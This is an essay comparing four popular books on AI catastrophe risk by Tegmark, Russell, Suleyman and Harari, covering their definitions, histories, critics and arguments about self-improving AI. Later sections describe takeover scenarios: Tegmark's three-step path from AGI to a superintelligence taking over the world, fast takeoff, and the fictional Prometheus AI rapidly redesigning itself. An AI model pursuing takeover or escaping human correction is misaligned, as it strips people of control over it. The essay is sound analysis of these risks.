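# Four popular books that argue AI catastrophe is a real risk: Life 3.0, Human Compatible, The Coming Wave and Nexus

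## The four books, their authors and their verdicts

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023) and Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus* (2024) were written for readers with no training in computing. All four conclude that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, but they mean different things by the word. Tegmark and Russell fear that people will lose control of a machine much more intelligent than they are. Suleyman is more afraid of what people will do with cheap, powerful tools, and of what will happen to the governments that have to respond. Harari asks who, or what, will make the decisions in a society that runs on computers.

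Only Tegmark, a physicist, and Russell, a computer scientist, are scientists. Suleyman is an AI entrepreneur who wrote his book with Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher. Harari is a historian.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a person, and superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all of them. *The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman and Bhaskar, instead defines AGI as AI that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which is close to what other writers call superintelligence. The book calls an earlier stage "artificial capable intelligence", when systems can manage a wide range of complex tasks but aren't fully general. So when Suleyman said in 2023 that he expected AI to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years, he was not predicting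 AGI as he defines it.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want. Ordinary software can already fail at this. Suppose a driver asks a navigation app for the fastest way home, and the app sends her and a few hundred other drivers down a narrow street past a primary school just as lessons end. The app has met its goal of minimizing travel time, but that goal didn't include the children's safety. This mistake isn't catastrophic, and a programmer can fix it with an update. Tegmark and Russell are concerned with the same kind of mistake in a machine that people can no longer correct.

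An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass death or state collapse, whether or not humanity survives. Suleyman recalls a seminar at which a professor claimed that one person today probably has the capacity to kill a billion people with a synthetic pathogen. Killing that many people, roughly one in eight of everyone alive, would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild. If a machine or regime took permanent control of humanity, that could count as an existential disaster even if it killed no one.

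### Forerunners

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument about superintelligence in a 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, decades before any of the four books. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at all such activities could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the passage in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Writers now commonly use "singularity" for the point at which machines go far beyond any human in this way. James Barrat, an American author, brought the argument to general readers in *Our Final Invention* (2013), partly through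 interviews with AI researchers. A year later the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed it at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that such a machine would be very hard to control and might take over the world to reach whatever goal it had. Tegmark and Russell continue this line of argument, while Suleyman wanted little to do with it.

### The books

Tegmark is a Swedish-American cosmologist and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Before *Life 3.0* came out in August 2017, he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Its aims are largely those of the book. *Life 3.0* opens with a story in which an AI overtakes human intelligence and spreads through society. The next chapters cover the nature of intelligence, jobs, weapons and the pursuit of AGI, and the last ones cover physics, goals and consciousness.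 The title refers to life that could redesign its own body as well as its own knowledge.

The fifth chapter of *Life 3.0* describes twelve possible futures. Some are pleasant, such as one in which a "protector god" steps in only to prevent disasters. In the "zookeeper" future, a superintelligence keeps a few humans much as people keep animals. Humanity ends in three of the twelve: machines kill it off, machines succeed it as a sort of offspring, or it destroys itself through something like nuclear war or engineered disease. Tegmark endorses none of the twelve and asks readers which they would want. He does argue that a very capable machine can be dangerous without malice or consciousness if its goals differ from ours.

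Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, the textbook from which many AI researchers learned their subject. *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, argues that the field has the wrong definition of success. It begins with what intelligence is, in people and in machines, then covers the benefits Russell expects from AI and the breakthroughs still missing. Next he discusses the risk, answers the colleagues who dismiss it, and proposes a different way to build intelligent machines. He also wants tighter governance of research. According to Penguin Random House's summary of the book, his verdict is that people can avoid a conflict with superhuman machines, but only if researchers rethink AI from the ground up. This verdict is the most technical of the four and in one respect the most hopeful,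 since he thinks much of the trouble comes from a design choice.

Suleyman worked in charity and politics before he moved into AI. He dropped out of Oxford, where he was reading philosophy and theology, helped to start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims, and worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London. He then helped to found a consultancy that applied conflict resolution methods to social problems. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. It became one of the leading AI companies, and Google bought it in 2014. Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied work, moved to a policy role at Google, and left in 2022 to co-found Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up. He was its chief executive when *The Coming Wave* came out in September 2023. Publishers Weekly (2023) lists the book as by Suleyman "with" Bhaskar. They share the copyright, but the book is written in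 the first person as Suleyman.

Suleyman says he wants to reach the widest possible audience, and The Coming Wave has a glossary and a short prologue written by an AI system. He calls the first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". By containment he means society's ability to monitor, limit, control and if necessary shut down a technology. The first part of the book covers how technologies have spread in the past. The second covers the wave of the title, which is AI together with synthetic biology, the design of new organisms or redesign of existing ones. The third is about what the wave will do to the nation-state. The fourth proposes ten steps towards containment, which Publishers Weekly reports include government licences for the most sophisticated AI systems.

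His verdict is a dilemma. If the new tools spread freely, somebody will eventually use them to do terrible harm. If governments try to prevent this, they may end up watching everyone all the time. He thinks giving up the tools would also fail, because societies that stop developing technology tend to become unstable and collapse. He sees a narrow path between the two bad outcomes and thinks it gets narrower as the technology gets cheaper.

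Harari took his doctorate at Oxford in 2002 and teaches history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He was already famous for *Sapiens*, a history of the human species, when he published *Nexus* for the same broad public in September 2024. The book is about what he calls information networks, which are people, documents and now computers, linked by the information they exchange. Much of it is history, including the making of the Bible, early modern witch-hunts and the totalitarian states of the twentieth century. It then turns to computers, and finally to politics. The description by his publisher, Penguin Random House, calls AI a new network that "threatens to annihilate us", which is blunter than the book's argument. Harari mostly fears political harm. Democracies may lose the shared conversation they depend on, and computers may come to make decisions about people that those people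 can neither understand nor challenge. He regards the outcome as open.

The four men have different kinds of expertise, which a general reader could easily miss. Russell is the only one who had spent his whole career in AI research. Suleyman can speak better than the other three about how AI companies and their backers behave, because he has seen it himself, but he concedes that he is biased on whether any of this matters. Harari knows much more about witch-hunters than about software. Nobody had built a superintelligence when these books came out, so on that subject even Russell and Tegmark have to argue their case rather than rely on their standing as scientists.

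### What each author means by catastrophe

| Author and book | The catastrophe | Where the harm comes from | How capable the AI must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | Loss of control to a superintelligence | A machine whose goals differ from ours | Superintelligent |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | Loss of control to a superintelligence | A machine pursuing a fixed objective that leaves out something people care about | Superintelligent |
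| Suleyman, *The Coming Wave* | Misuse, and states too weak to cope with it | Criminals, hostile states and accidents, or governments that overreact to them | Capable at many tasks, without full generality |
| Harari, *Nexus* | Collapse of democratic information systems, or rule by non-human decision-makers | Computers that decide and communicate, and people who hand them that power | Able to make decisions and produce convincing language |

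A reader can check Suleyman's and Harari's arguments against the AI systems that companies already sell, because the harms they describe don't require much more capable AI. Today's systems give only hints about the superintelligence Tegmark and Russell have in mind. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could reject Tegmark's and Russell's arguments and still accept Suleyman's and Harari's.

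The books also differ over extinction. Tegmark and Russell treat it as one of the main possibilities. In his opening chapter, Suleyman writes of an existential threat to nation-states, meaning that they might stop functioning, not that humanity might end. According to *Book review*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, he mentions "an existential risk to the species" only much later, and the overall tone is calmer than such phrases suggest. The reviewer also found him vague about what failure would look like, and counted only one sentence on avoiding autonomy and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves its own design), the process central to Good's argument.

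Suleyman chose this deliberately. He knows the case about runaway superintelligence well and thinks it has done harm. In September 2023, the month the book was published, Fortune (2023) reported his remark to *MIT Technology Review* that talk of existential risk had been "a completely bonkers distraction" from more practical issues such as privacy, bias and facial recognition. In another interview, he said that policymakers who heard about self-improving machines taking over dismissed the whole subject as speculative and none of their business, so he would rather talk about misuse. Some of this impatience appears in the book. SPE's *The Coming Wave*, a review on a British website, says that Suleyman sidesteps the debate about AGI and consciousness, and quotes him from page 75: "All that matters is what the system can do."

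Suleyman is still no sceptic about the technology. He founded DeepMind to replicate and then surpass human intelligence, and his three-year forecast was bold. He objects to where people direct their attention, but this fits awkwardly with his first chapter. There he lists engineered pandemics, automated wars and huge cyberattacks, grants that each may be unlikely, and argues that even a slim chance of something so bad demands urgent attention. Tegmark or Russell could make the same argument about losing control of a superintelligence. To reject their argument, Suleyman must also claim either that their scenario is far less likely than an engineered pandemic or that discussing it crowds out everything else. In the interview he gave the second reason, which concerns how policymakers react and leaves open whether the scenario is likely.

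Russell and Harari both wrote endorsements for *The Coming Wave*, printed at the front of the paperback, and each emphasized concerns similar to his own. Harari praised its account of the "existential dangers" of AI and biotechnology. Russell called it a road map for keeping power over entities far more powerful than ourselves, which is almost word for word the problem *Human Compatible* addresses.

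## How each book tells the history of AI

All four books describe the March 2016 match in Seoul in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In Life 3.0, Tegmark says the match showed that a machine could have something like intuition and creativity. In Human Compatible, Russell mentions the money and attention that AlphaGo brought to AI. Suleyman, who co-wrote The Coming Wave, had co-founded DeepMind. In Nexus, Harari focuses on a strategy that nobody had seen before and nobody could explain.

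The four books place the match in very different histories, though. Life 3.0 begins with the birth of the universe, Human Compatible with ancient ideas about rational action, The Coming Wave with fire and stone tools, and Nexus with Stone Age storytellers. Each book's later argument depends on a premise drawn from its history, so it matters whether the history is right.

### From the Big Bang to AlphaGo

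In *Our Next Billion Years* (2017), an excerpt from *Life 3.0* in Discover magazine, Tegmark describes a universe that had no beauty or purpose for most of its 13.8 billion years because nobody was there to observe it. He thinks life could spread to other galaxies and last for billions or trillions of years, but that the universe would become meaningless again if life died out. If he is right and there is no life elsewhere, an AI disaster could destroy nearly all the value the universe might ever contain, as well as the people alive at the time.

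Tegmark defines life broadly, as a process that can keep its complexity and replicate, so a machine could count as alive. Another excerpt, Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, sets out his three stages of life, which differ in how much of itself a living thing can design. He uses "hardware" to mean its body and "software" to mean everything it uses to process information and decide what to do.

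A bacterium is Life 1.0. It may swim towards sugar because its DNA contains a rule: if the sugar reading has dropped in the last couple of seconds, change direction. A bacterium can't learn a different rule. Only evolution can change its software or hardware, and that takes many generations.

People are Life 2.0 because they can't redesign their bodies but can learn languages, trades and sports. Tegmark estimates that human DNA stores about a gigabyte of information and the connections in an adult brain about 100 terabytes, a hundred thousand times as much, so most of what an adult knows has to come from learning. Learning is also much faster than evolution. For example, a girl who finds out that she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts at once.

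Life 3.0 could redesign its body as well. Nothing on Earth can do this yet, though Tegmark says the boundaries are fuzzy and would call mice Life 1.1 and people with pacemakers Life 2.1. He dates Life 1.0 to about 4 billion years ago and Life 2.0 to about 100,000 years ago, and reports that many researchers think Life 3.0 may arrive this century. This sequence makes AI look like the next stage in the development of life.

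Critics have questioned Tegmark's scheme. Physics Today's *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* objects that his definition of life would include a thermostat and might exclude a bacterium. This is weak, since thermostats don't replicate and the bacterium is Tegmark's own example. Impett makes a better objection in *Prometheus Wired*, a review in New Left Review. He traces the idea of life as information processing to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, which grew out of American work on radar and weapons in the Second World War. Impett thinks Tegmark wrongly treats brains as if they kept hardware and software completely separate, as today's computers do. Learning physically changes the connections in a brain, so a person who learns French has altered her hardware too. That blurs the scheme's second stage, but it doesn't show that a machine could never redesign itself.

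The economist Robin Hanson, in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, complains that the title *Life 3.0* is misleading. It refers to life that redesigns its hardware, but the core of the book is about AI that rewrites its own software, which people already do in Tegmark's scheme. The three stages therefore can't explain why a machine that rewrote its software would become so much more capable than us, and Tegmark has to argue for this separately.

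In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark takes his picture of progress in AI from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In a 1997 passage that Alan D. Thompson reprints in *AI: The Great Flood*, Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape, with the tasks hardest for computers on the highest ground, and computer performance as water slowly flooding it. The water had covered the lowlands of arithmetic and rote memorization long ago and had just reached the foothills, where Moravec put chess and theorem proving. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, and he expected the water to cover them within another half century. Tegmark adds a critical sea level, at which machines become able to design AI. Above it, machines can raise the water themselves, perhaps much faster than people can.

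*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) illustrates AI's progress by describing a video Tegmark saw in 2014 of a DeepMind program learning Atari games. The program started with no information about games. It received numbers representing the colours on the screen and the current score, and had to choose which keys to press. A neural network, which is software that learns by adjusting many internal numbers, estimated how many points each key would bring on average, and the program pressed the key with the highest estimate. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a wall to knock out bricks, it began by missing almost every ball. Later it learned a trick its programmers hadn't known, which was to drill a hole through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and scored quickly.

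DeepMind tried the same method on 49 Atari games, and it beat the company's human testers on 29 of them. Tegmark concludes that the technique is completely general. A robot could teach itself to walk this way if it got points for making progress. But each program the method produced was narrow. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that had mastered Breakout couldn't play Pong.

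AlphaGo combined neural networks with an older kind of program that searched through the most promising sequences of moves. One network estimated who would win from a given position, and another predicted likely next moves. Impett contrasts AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue judged positions by a measure based on chess experts' knowledge and never learned from its mistakes. AlphaGo first imitated recorded human games and then improved by playing against itself. On the 37th move of the second game, it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where Go players had always preferred the third or fourth. About fifty moves later, that stone proved decisive. Most Go experts had expected a machine to need another decade to beat a top player.

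Tegmark thinks the kind of AI that plays Go could soon challenge the best human strategists in investment, politics and war. This is a large step from Go, which has fixed rules and a board both players can see in full. Tegmark admits that real strategy involves psychology and missing information, but replies that programs have already coped with these in poker. However, poker still has rules and a clear winner, which politics often lacks.

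Tegmark was too cautious about language in Life 3.0. In 2017, programs did very badly on puzzles that asked what a pronoun referred to. One asked whether "they" meant the councillors or the demonstrators when a city refused the demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". By the early 2020s, language models could solve most such puzzles.

Tegmark sees these episodes as part of progress that has been "fairly steady" for years, and says journalists announce a breakthrough only when it leads to an exciting new product. This plays down the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s, when disappointed backers cut their funding. He also says people have always made technology safe by learning from mistakes, as when they invented seat belts after car crashes. He argues that this approach will fail once a single accident can outweigh all the benefits of a technology.

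Hanson draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He argues that technology has mostly improved gradually, that teams have usually had only modest leads over rivals, and that it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems before trying to prevent more of them. He thinks the closest precedent for a sudden gain in general intelligence is our ancestors' ability to talk, reason and copy one another, and humans then needed roughly a million years to take over. Tegmark agrees that progress has been steady so far but expects AI to be different in future. Past progress can't support that expectation, so it depends on his argument about self-improving machines.

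### The history of a definition

Russell also writes about a bacterium that swims towards sugar, but he asks why anyone would call its behaviour intelligent. He answers that a creature is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. *Human Compatible* follows this idea from Aristotle to modern computing. Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for instance, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. In 1662 the French theologian Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by proposing that people weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli replaced money in this calculation with utility, or how much an outcome is worth to the person concerned.

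In modern notation, a rational agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*) is its utility. Suppose someone can stake half of her savings on the toss of a fair coin. On average she will neither gain nor lose money. But Bernoulli thought utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, so each extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. On that assumption, losing would reduce her utility by about 0.69 and winning would increase it by only about 0.41, so she should refuse the bet.

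In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory firmer foundations by proving that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions will act as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, Russell presents their work as the culmination of the line that began with Aristotle.

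But the theorem concerns someone who already has preferences, and a machine has none until somebody gives it an objective. Russell thinks AI researchers adopted the theory without seeing how much this matters. Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines could think, and in 1956 John McCarthy and a few colleagues held a summer meeting at Dartmouth College that is usually considered the start of the field. Researchers went on to build machines that optimize a fixed objective supplied by people, which Russell calls the standard model. He finds the same approach in economics, control theory and operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organizations efficiently. The rest of his book depends on the premise that if the objective is wrong, a more capable machine will be better at achieving the wrong thing.

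The computer scientist Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play draughts better than he could. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that if people use a machine whose operation they can't effectively interfere with, they "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want. Russell complains that the field carried on regardless. He imagines a superior alien civilization emailing humanity that it will arrive in a few decades, and humanity sending back an out-of-office reply. In discussing how soon AI might arrive, he also tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy just before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

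Russell exaggerates if he means that AI researchers never asked what would follow from success. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Samuel rebutted Wiener's warning in the same journal within months, and Good's essay on the intelligence explosion followed in 1965. A fairer claim is that these warnings had little effect on how researchers built their systems.

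Human Compatible also makes the link from Aristotle to AI a little too direct. Aristotle thought a good person needed virtue to have the right ends and practical skill to reach them. AI researchers adopted his account of means and left the ends to whoever was writing the program. This helps Russell's case, since it suggests that the gap he criticizes was not in Aristotle's theory.

How closely AI practice follows the standard model is harder to settle. Most machine learning does optimize a fixed measure, such as the proportion of games won in AlphaGo's case. But training a program on a measure doesn't guarantee that the program will pursue it as its own goal, and Russell's history of rational choice doesn't deal with this complication. Because it is a history of ideas, it also says little about the investors, companies and governments that decided which machines people built. Suleyman puts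 them at the centre of his history.

### Waves, and attempts to stop them

*The Coming Wave* presents AI as the latest case in a general history of technology. Suleyman focuses mainly on general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which have many uses. He defines a wave as a group of technologies that arrive at about the same time, driven by one or more general-purpose technologies. He argues that these technologies nearly always spread, because demand pushes prices down and lower prices create more demand.

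Suleyman also argues that inventors lose control of what they make. In *From the Page*, an excerpt from *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman (2025) notes that Thomas Edison invented the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most people wanted to play music. Alfred Nobel meant his explosives only for mining and railways. The makers of refrigerators did not intend to damage the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

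In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs write that professional historians of technology would criticize the wave metaphor as simplistic. They don't name any who have, but the historian David Edgerton made a similar criticism of other books in *The Shock of the Old* (2006). He argued that histories arranged around inventions misrepresent the technology people use, since old tools survive for decades beside new ones and many inventions fail. Suleyman's evidence has the same problem, because a technology gets onto a list of general-purpose technologies only by spreading. The list therefore can't show how often promising technologies fail to spread or how often people stop them.

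His cases of attempted restraint are a better test. Istanbul had no officially approved press for books in Ottoman Turkish until 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Many histories attribute the delay to a ban by the sultans. Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), found the evidence for a ban very thin and traced much of the story to European writers. Jewish printers were already working in Istanbul in the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. Suleyman concedes that the restrictions applied to Arabic characters, and that printing in Arabic script was expensive and difficult. On that reading, the Ottoman case has more to do with weak demand for an expensive technology than with a state's power to stop one.

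Suleyman also cites Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who shut out most foreigners and their inventions for more than two hundred years. The best-known example is the gun. Portuguese traders brought muskets to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using thousands of them. After the shoguns had unified the country, they restricted gunmaking to licensed smiths, and production fell. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made this famous as the story of a country that went back to the sword, but the guns never disappeared, and many villagers kept them to frighten animals away from their crops. The shoguns had no major wars for most of this time, and their closed system broke down soon after American warships arrived in 1853. This fits Suleyman's argument fairly well, since restraint lasted until a stronger rival arrived.

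The Coming Wave treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, South Africa dismantled the ones it had built, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Suleyman attributes this to the cost and difficulty of building them, the fear of retaliation, treaties and a good deal of luck, and he describes accidents that nearly ended in disaster. Luck did play a part, but governments also limited the spread of a weapon that many states wanted, largely because they could control the scarce materials needed to make it.

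The CFCs on his own list also weaken his argument, because governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out and largely succeeded, helped by cheaper substitutes. Regulation is also one reason nuclear power spread much less than its early supporters expected. Hanson goes too far when he claims, in his argument with Tegmark, that excessive regulation has "arguably killed" nuclear power, since more than 400 reactors are still running.

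These cases support a weaker premise than the one Suleyman starts with. A useful technology is hard to hold back forever, especially when rivals compete for it. But governments have limited or delayed some technologies for decades when they were costly, depended on something scarce or had a substitute. Suleyman relies on the possibility of delay when he turns to remedies. Mitcham and Fuchs quote his view that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable."

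Suleyman's account of DeepMind adds events he witnessed. He was at the company in 2012 when its Atari program discovered the tunnel trick in Breakout that amazed Tegmark two years later. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, in Wuzhen, China. Suleyman compares the effect on China to Sputnik's effect on the United States. Two months after the match, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Such a large plan takes longer than that to prepare, so the match was probably not the main cause, though it may have helped to win support. Suleyman uses the story to show that competition between states makes AI harder to contain.

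An insider's history has an obvious weakness because the author is describing his own conduct. Suleyman recalls insisting, when he helped found DeepMind, that ethics and safety should count alongside profit. Mitcham and Fuchs observe that he presents himself as a model for other critics of technology, who he thinks should build things themselves.

### Scripture, witches and files

Suleyman and Harari disagree about the printing press. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman writes that it catalysed the Scientific Revolution. In *Nexus*, Harari thinks a press will spread nonsense as readily as science, and he uses this example to attack what he calls the naive view of information. According to this view, more information leads people to the truth, which makes them wiser and more powerful, so the cure for false information is more information.

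Harari rejects the first step. The Kirkus review of *Nexus* quotes his claim that "most information is not an attempt to represent reality." In his view, information mainly connects people. A holy book or a national myth can unite millions of people whether or not it is accurate. A large society needs some truth, because an army that believes false things about gunpowder will lose. It also needs order, and a comforting fiction is often easier to produce and agree on than a complicated fact. Harari therefore expects networks to become more powerful without necessarily becoming wiser.

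Harari's first long example in Nexus is the Bible. Early Christians had many sacred texts, and church leaders spent centuries deciding which belonged in the New Testament. They kept the First Letter to Timothy, which tells women to be silent and submit, and left out the Acts of Paul and Thecla, in which a woman preaches. Harari argues that believers treated the book as infallible even though fallible men had chosen its contents, and that nobody could amend it afterwards.

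The witch-hunts are Harari's main evidence about print. In the 1480s Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, tried to prosecute witches in Innsbruck until the local bishop expelled him. Kramer responded by writing the *Malleus Maleficarum*, or *Hammer of Witches* (1486), a manual on how to detect and destroy witches. Printers sold it across Europe. According to *Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus*, a review on Bellamy's website, Harari argues that the manual helped to spread witch-hunting and make it seem legitimate. Courts executed perhaps 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft in early modern Europe. Every new confession under torture added information about witches without bringing anyone closer to the truth.

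Harari finds something similar in the Soviet Union under Stalin. In the early 1930s officials classified huge numbers of peasants as kulaks, supposedly rich farmers who exploited their neighbours. The officials had quotas to fill, so they had to find kulaks whether or not there were any. Once the label was in a person's file, the whole family faced the consequences. The state collected enormous amounts of information, but its officials were afraid to report bad news to their superiors, and it had no reliable way to discover its mistakes.

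The most recent episode is Facebook's role in Myanmar, where in 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Facebook's algorithms had promoted whatever kept users engaged, which hateful posts did very well. Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024) quotes Harari's complaint that the algorithms reduced all human emotions to "a single catchall category: engagement". Nobody had told the algorithms to incite violence, and for Harari this already sets them apart from a printing press, which can't decide what to print.

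In Nexus, Harari thinks self-correcting mechanisms separate good information networks from bad ones. Scientists review one another's papers and repeat experiments, and can make a career by proving a famous colleague wrong. Voters can remove a government, and newspapers and courts can expose its errors between elections. Kirkus Reviews notes that Harari praises the American constitution because it allows for amendments, and that he sees the history of supposedly infallible holy books as a lesson for anyone hoping to create an infallible AI. He uses this history to support the premise that AI will make mistakes and that societies without strong self-correcting mechanisms won't be able to fix them.

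Print explains less of the witch hunts than Harari suggests, though historians of witchcraft would recognize much of his story. The worst hunts came between about 1560 and 1650, roughly a century after Kramer's manual. Religious conflict, failed harvests and local courts that used torture with little supervision all contributed. Printers also sold books by sceptics, including the physician Johann Weyer, who attacked the trials in 1563. Spain and Italy had plenty of presses but executed relatively few witches. In Spain this was largely because the Inquisition demanded better evidence. One of its inquisitors, Alonso de Salazar Frías, investigated a panic in the Basque country and reported that he had found no proof of witchcraft. In 1614 the Inquisition adopted strict rules that made witch trials rare.

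This evidence supports Harari's claim that institutions matter more than the amount of information, since places with similar books had very different numbers of trials. But the institution that corrected itself was the Spanish Inquisition, part of a church that Harari presents as an example of weak self-correction, so his two types of institution are less distinct than he makes them out to be.

Harari also notes that Copernicus's 1543 book on the motion of the planets sold slowly, unlike the *Malleus*, and takes this as a sign that print did little for science by itself. But sales are a poor measure of a technical book's influence. The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich spent decades examining about 600 surviving copies of the first two editions, and reported in *The Book Nobody Read* (2004) that many of the leading astronomers of the period had owned the book and filled its margins with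 notes. Harari could still be right that astronomers needed habits of criticism as well as books, but the press seems to have helped them more than he allows.

The story of Myanmar needs similar care. The army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before most people there had a phone, and officers secretly ran Facebook pages to spread propaganda. Facebook employed very few people who could read Burmese. Its algorithms made the persecution worse, but it is hard to say by how much. A reviewer in Australian Book Review similarly spreads the blame for Robodebt, an Australian scheme in which a flawed automated system pursued welfare recipients for debts, to the politicians who handed their responsibilities to an algorithm as well as the people who wrote the code.

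Reviewers' general complaints about Harari's method are less damaging than these specific cases. Bellamy warns that a history running from the Stone Age to the present is bound to over-generalize, and suggests reading *Nexus* as "speculative historical fiction", though he doesn't identify any errors. Australian Book Review says that Harari sometimes cherry-picks. It notes that he treats ancient Mesopotamian records as the beginning of bureaucracy but says little about the mathematics in them, and that he leaves out recent technical progress in understanding how AI systems work and new proposals for controlling them. The last two omissions matter most because Harari's warning depends heavily on the claim that nobody can understand how these systems reach their decisions.

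### A break with the past, or more of the same

Tegmark and Russell stress a break with the past. Tegmark thinks AI may begin a third stage of life, and that learning from mistakes will no longer work when it does. Russell thinks the standard model did little harm while machines were weak but will become dangerous as they grow strong. Neither can prove this from history, because both say that nothing like it has happened before.

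Suleyman and Harari stress how AI repeats patterns from earlier technologies, which gives them far more historical evidence. It also gives their critics more, since people have adapted to printing, electricity and cars without civilization collapsing. Both reply that AI is different. Suleyman thinks it is more general and develops faster than earlier technologies, and Harari thinks it can make decisions and create ideas by itself. But the more they rely on these differences, the weaker their historical examples become as evidence about AI.

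The four arguments also depend on their histories to very different degrees. Harari can refute the naive view with one clear case in which more information failed to bring more truth, and the witch-hunts are enough even if print was only one of several causes. Russell needs to show that researchers have relied on objectives that somebody has to get right, which would be true whatever Aristotle had written. Suleyman has the hardest task because he claims that technologies nearly always escape restraint, so every success in restraining one, from nuclear weapons to CFCs, weakens his case a little. The past supports Tegmark's argument least, because steady progress so far is compatible with both a sudden leap and more steady progress.

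## Rapid self-improvement and who ends up in control

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark begins his case for a sudden leap in AI by defining intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". By this standard a machine needs no feelings, consciousness or body to be intelligent. A chess program is intelligent in a very narrow way, while a nurse who plays chess badly can do thousands of things the program can't. AGI would match the breadth of human abilities.

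He then argues that intelligence depends on computation and not on the material that carries it out, which he calls substrate independence. The same program, for example, can run on vacuum tubes or silicon chips. Engineers can build a circuit for any computation from enough copies of one component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. If brains are intelligent because of the computations their neurons perform, systems made of other materials could be intelligent too.

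The philosopher John Searle objected to this sort of reasoning by pointing out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. His objection is a serious one to claims about machine consciousness, but it is weak here, because a computer simulating a chess player makes real chess moves, and Tegmark's definition of intelligence requires only that the machine accomplish its goals.

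Estimates of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence vary widely. Tegmark reports that simulating a brain might take about 10^17 arithmetical operations a second, roughly the speed of the $300 million supercomputer that was the fastest in 2016. Moravec got a much lower figure by scaling up from the retina. He estimated that a computer needs a billion operations a second to do a retina's work, and that a whole brain does ten thousand times as much. That comes to 10^13 operations a second, within reach of a well-optimized $1,000 computer in 2015. Tegmark says nobody knows the right number, but he thinks lack of hardware is no longer a strong argument against AGI.

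The decisive step comes when machines can design AI themselves, a point Tegmark calls the critical sea level. He thinks only the laws of physics would ultimately limit the improvement that follows. Humans dominate other animals by outsmarting them, so a superintelligence might dominate humans in the same way. He summarizes the path to a takeover in three steps: build AGI, use it to create superintelligence, then use or unleash the superintelligence to take over the world. He admits that his reasons for thinking each step possible are "frustratingly vague".

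The speed of AI self-improvement affects who ends up in control. In a "fast takeoff", AI would improve itself from below human level to far above it within days or weeks, and a rival six months behind would have no time to catch up. Tegmark calls the outcome "unipolar" if one group or machine ends up controlling the Earth.

### The Omega team

*Life 3.0* opens with a story, also published in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, about such a takeoff. The Omegas, a secret group inside a technology company, have built an AI called Prometheus. It is worse than people at many things, but the Omegas have focused on making it good at programming AI systems because they accept Good's argument about an intelligence explosion.

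| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, 9 a.m. | Prometheus starts work, slightly worse than the team at programming AI but vastly faster |
| 10 a.m. | It finishes its first redesign, still below human level |
| 2 p.m. | Version 5.0 far exceeds the team's benchmarks |
| Friday night | Version 10.0 starts to earn money from online chores |
| Sunday night | The team watches the first animated film Prometheus has made |
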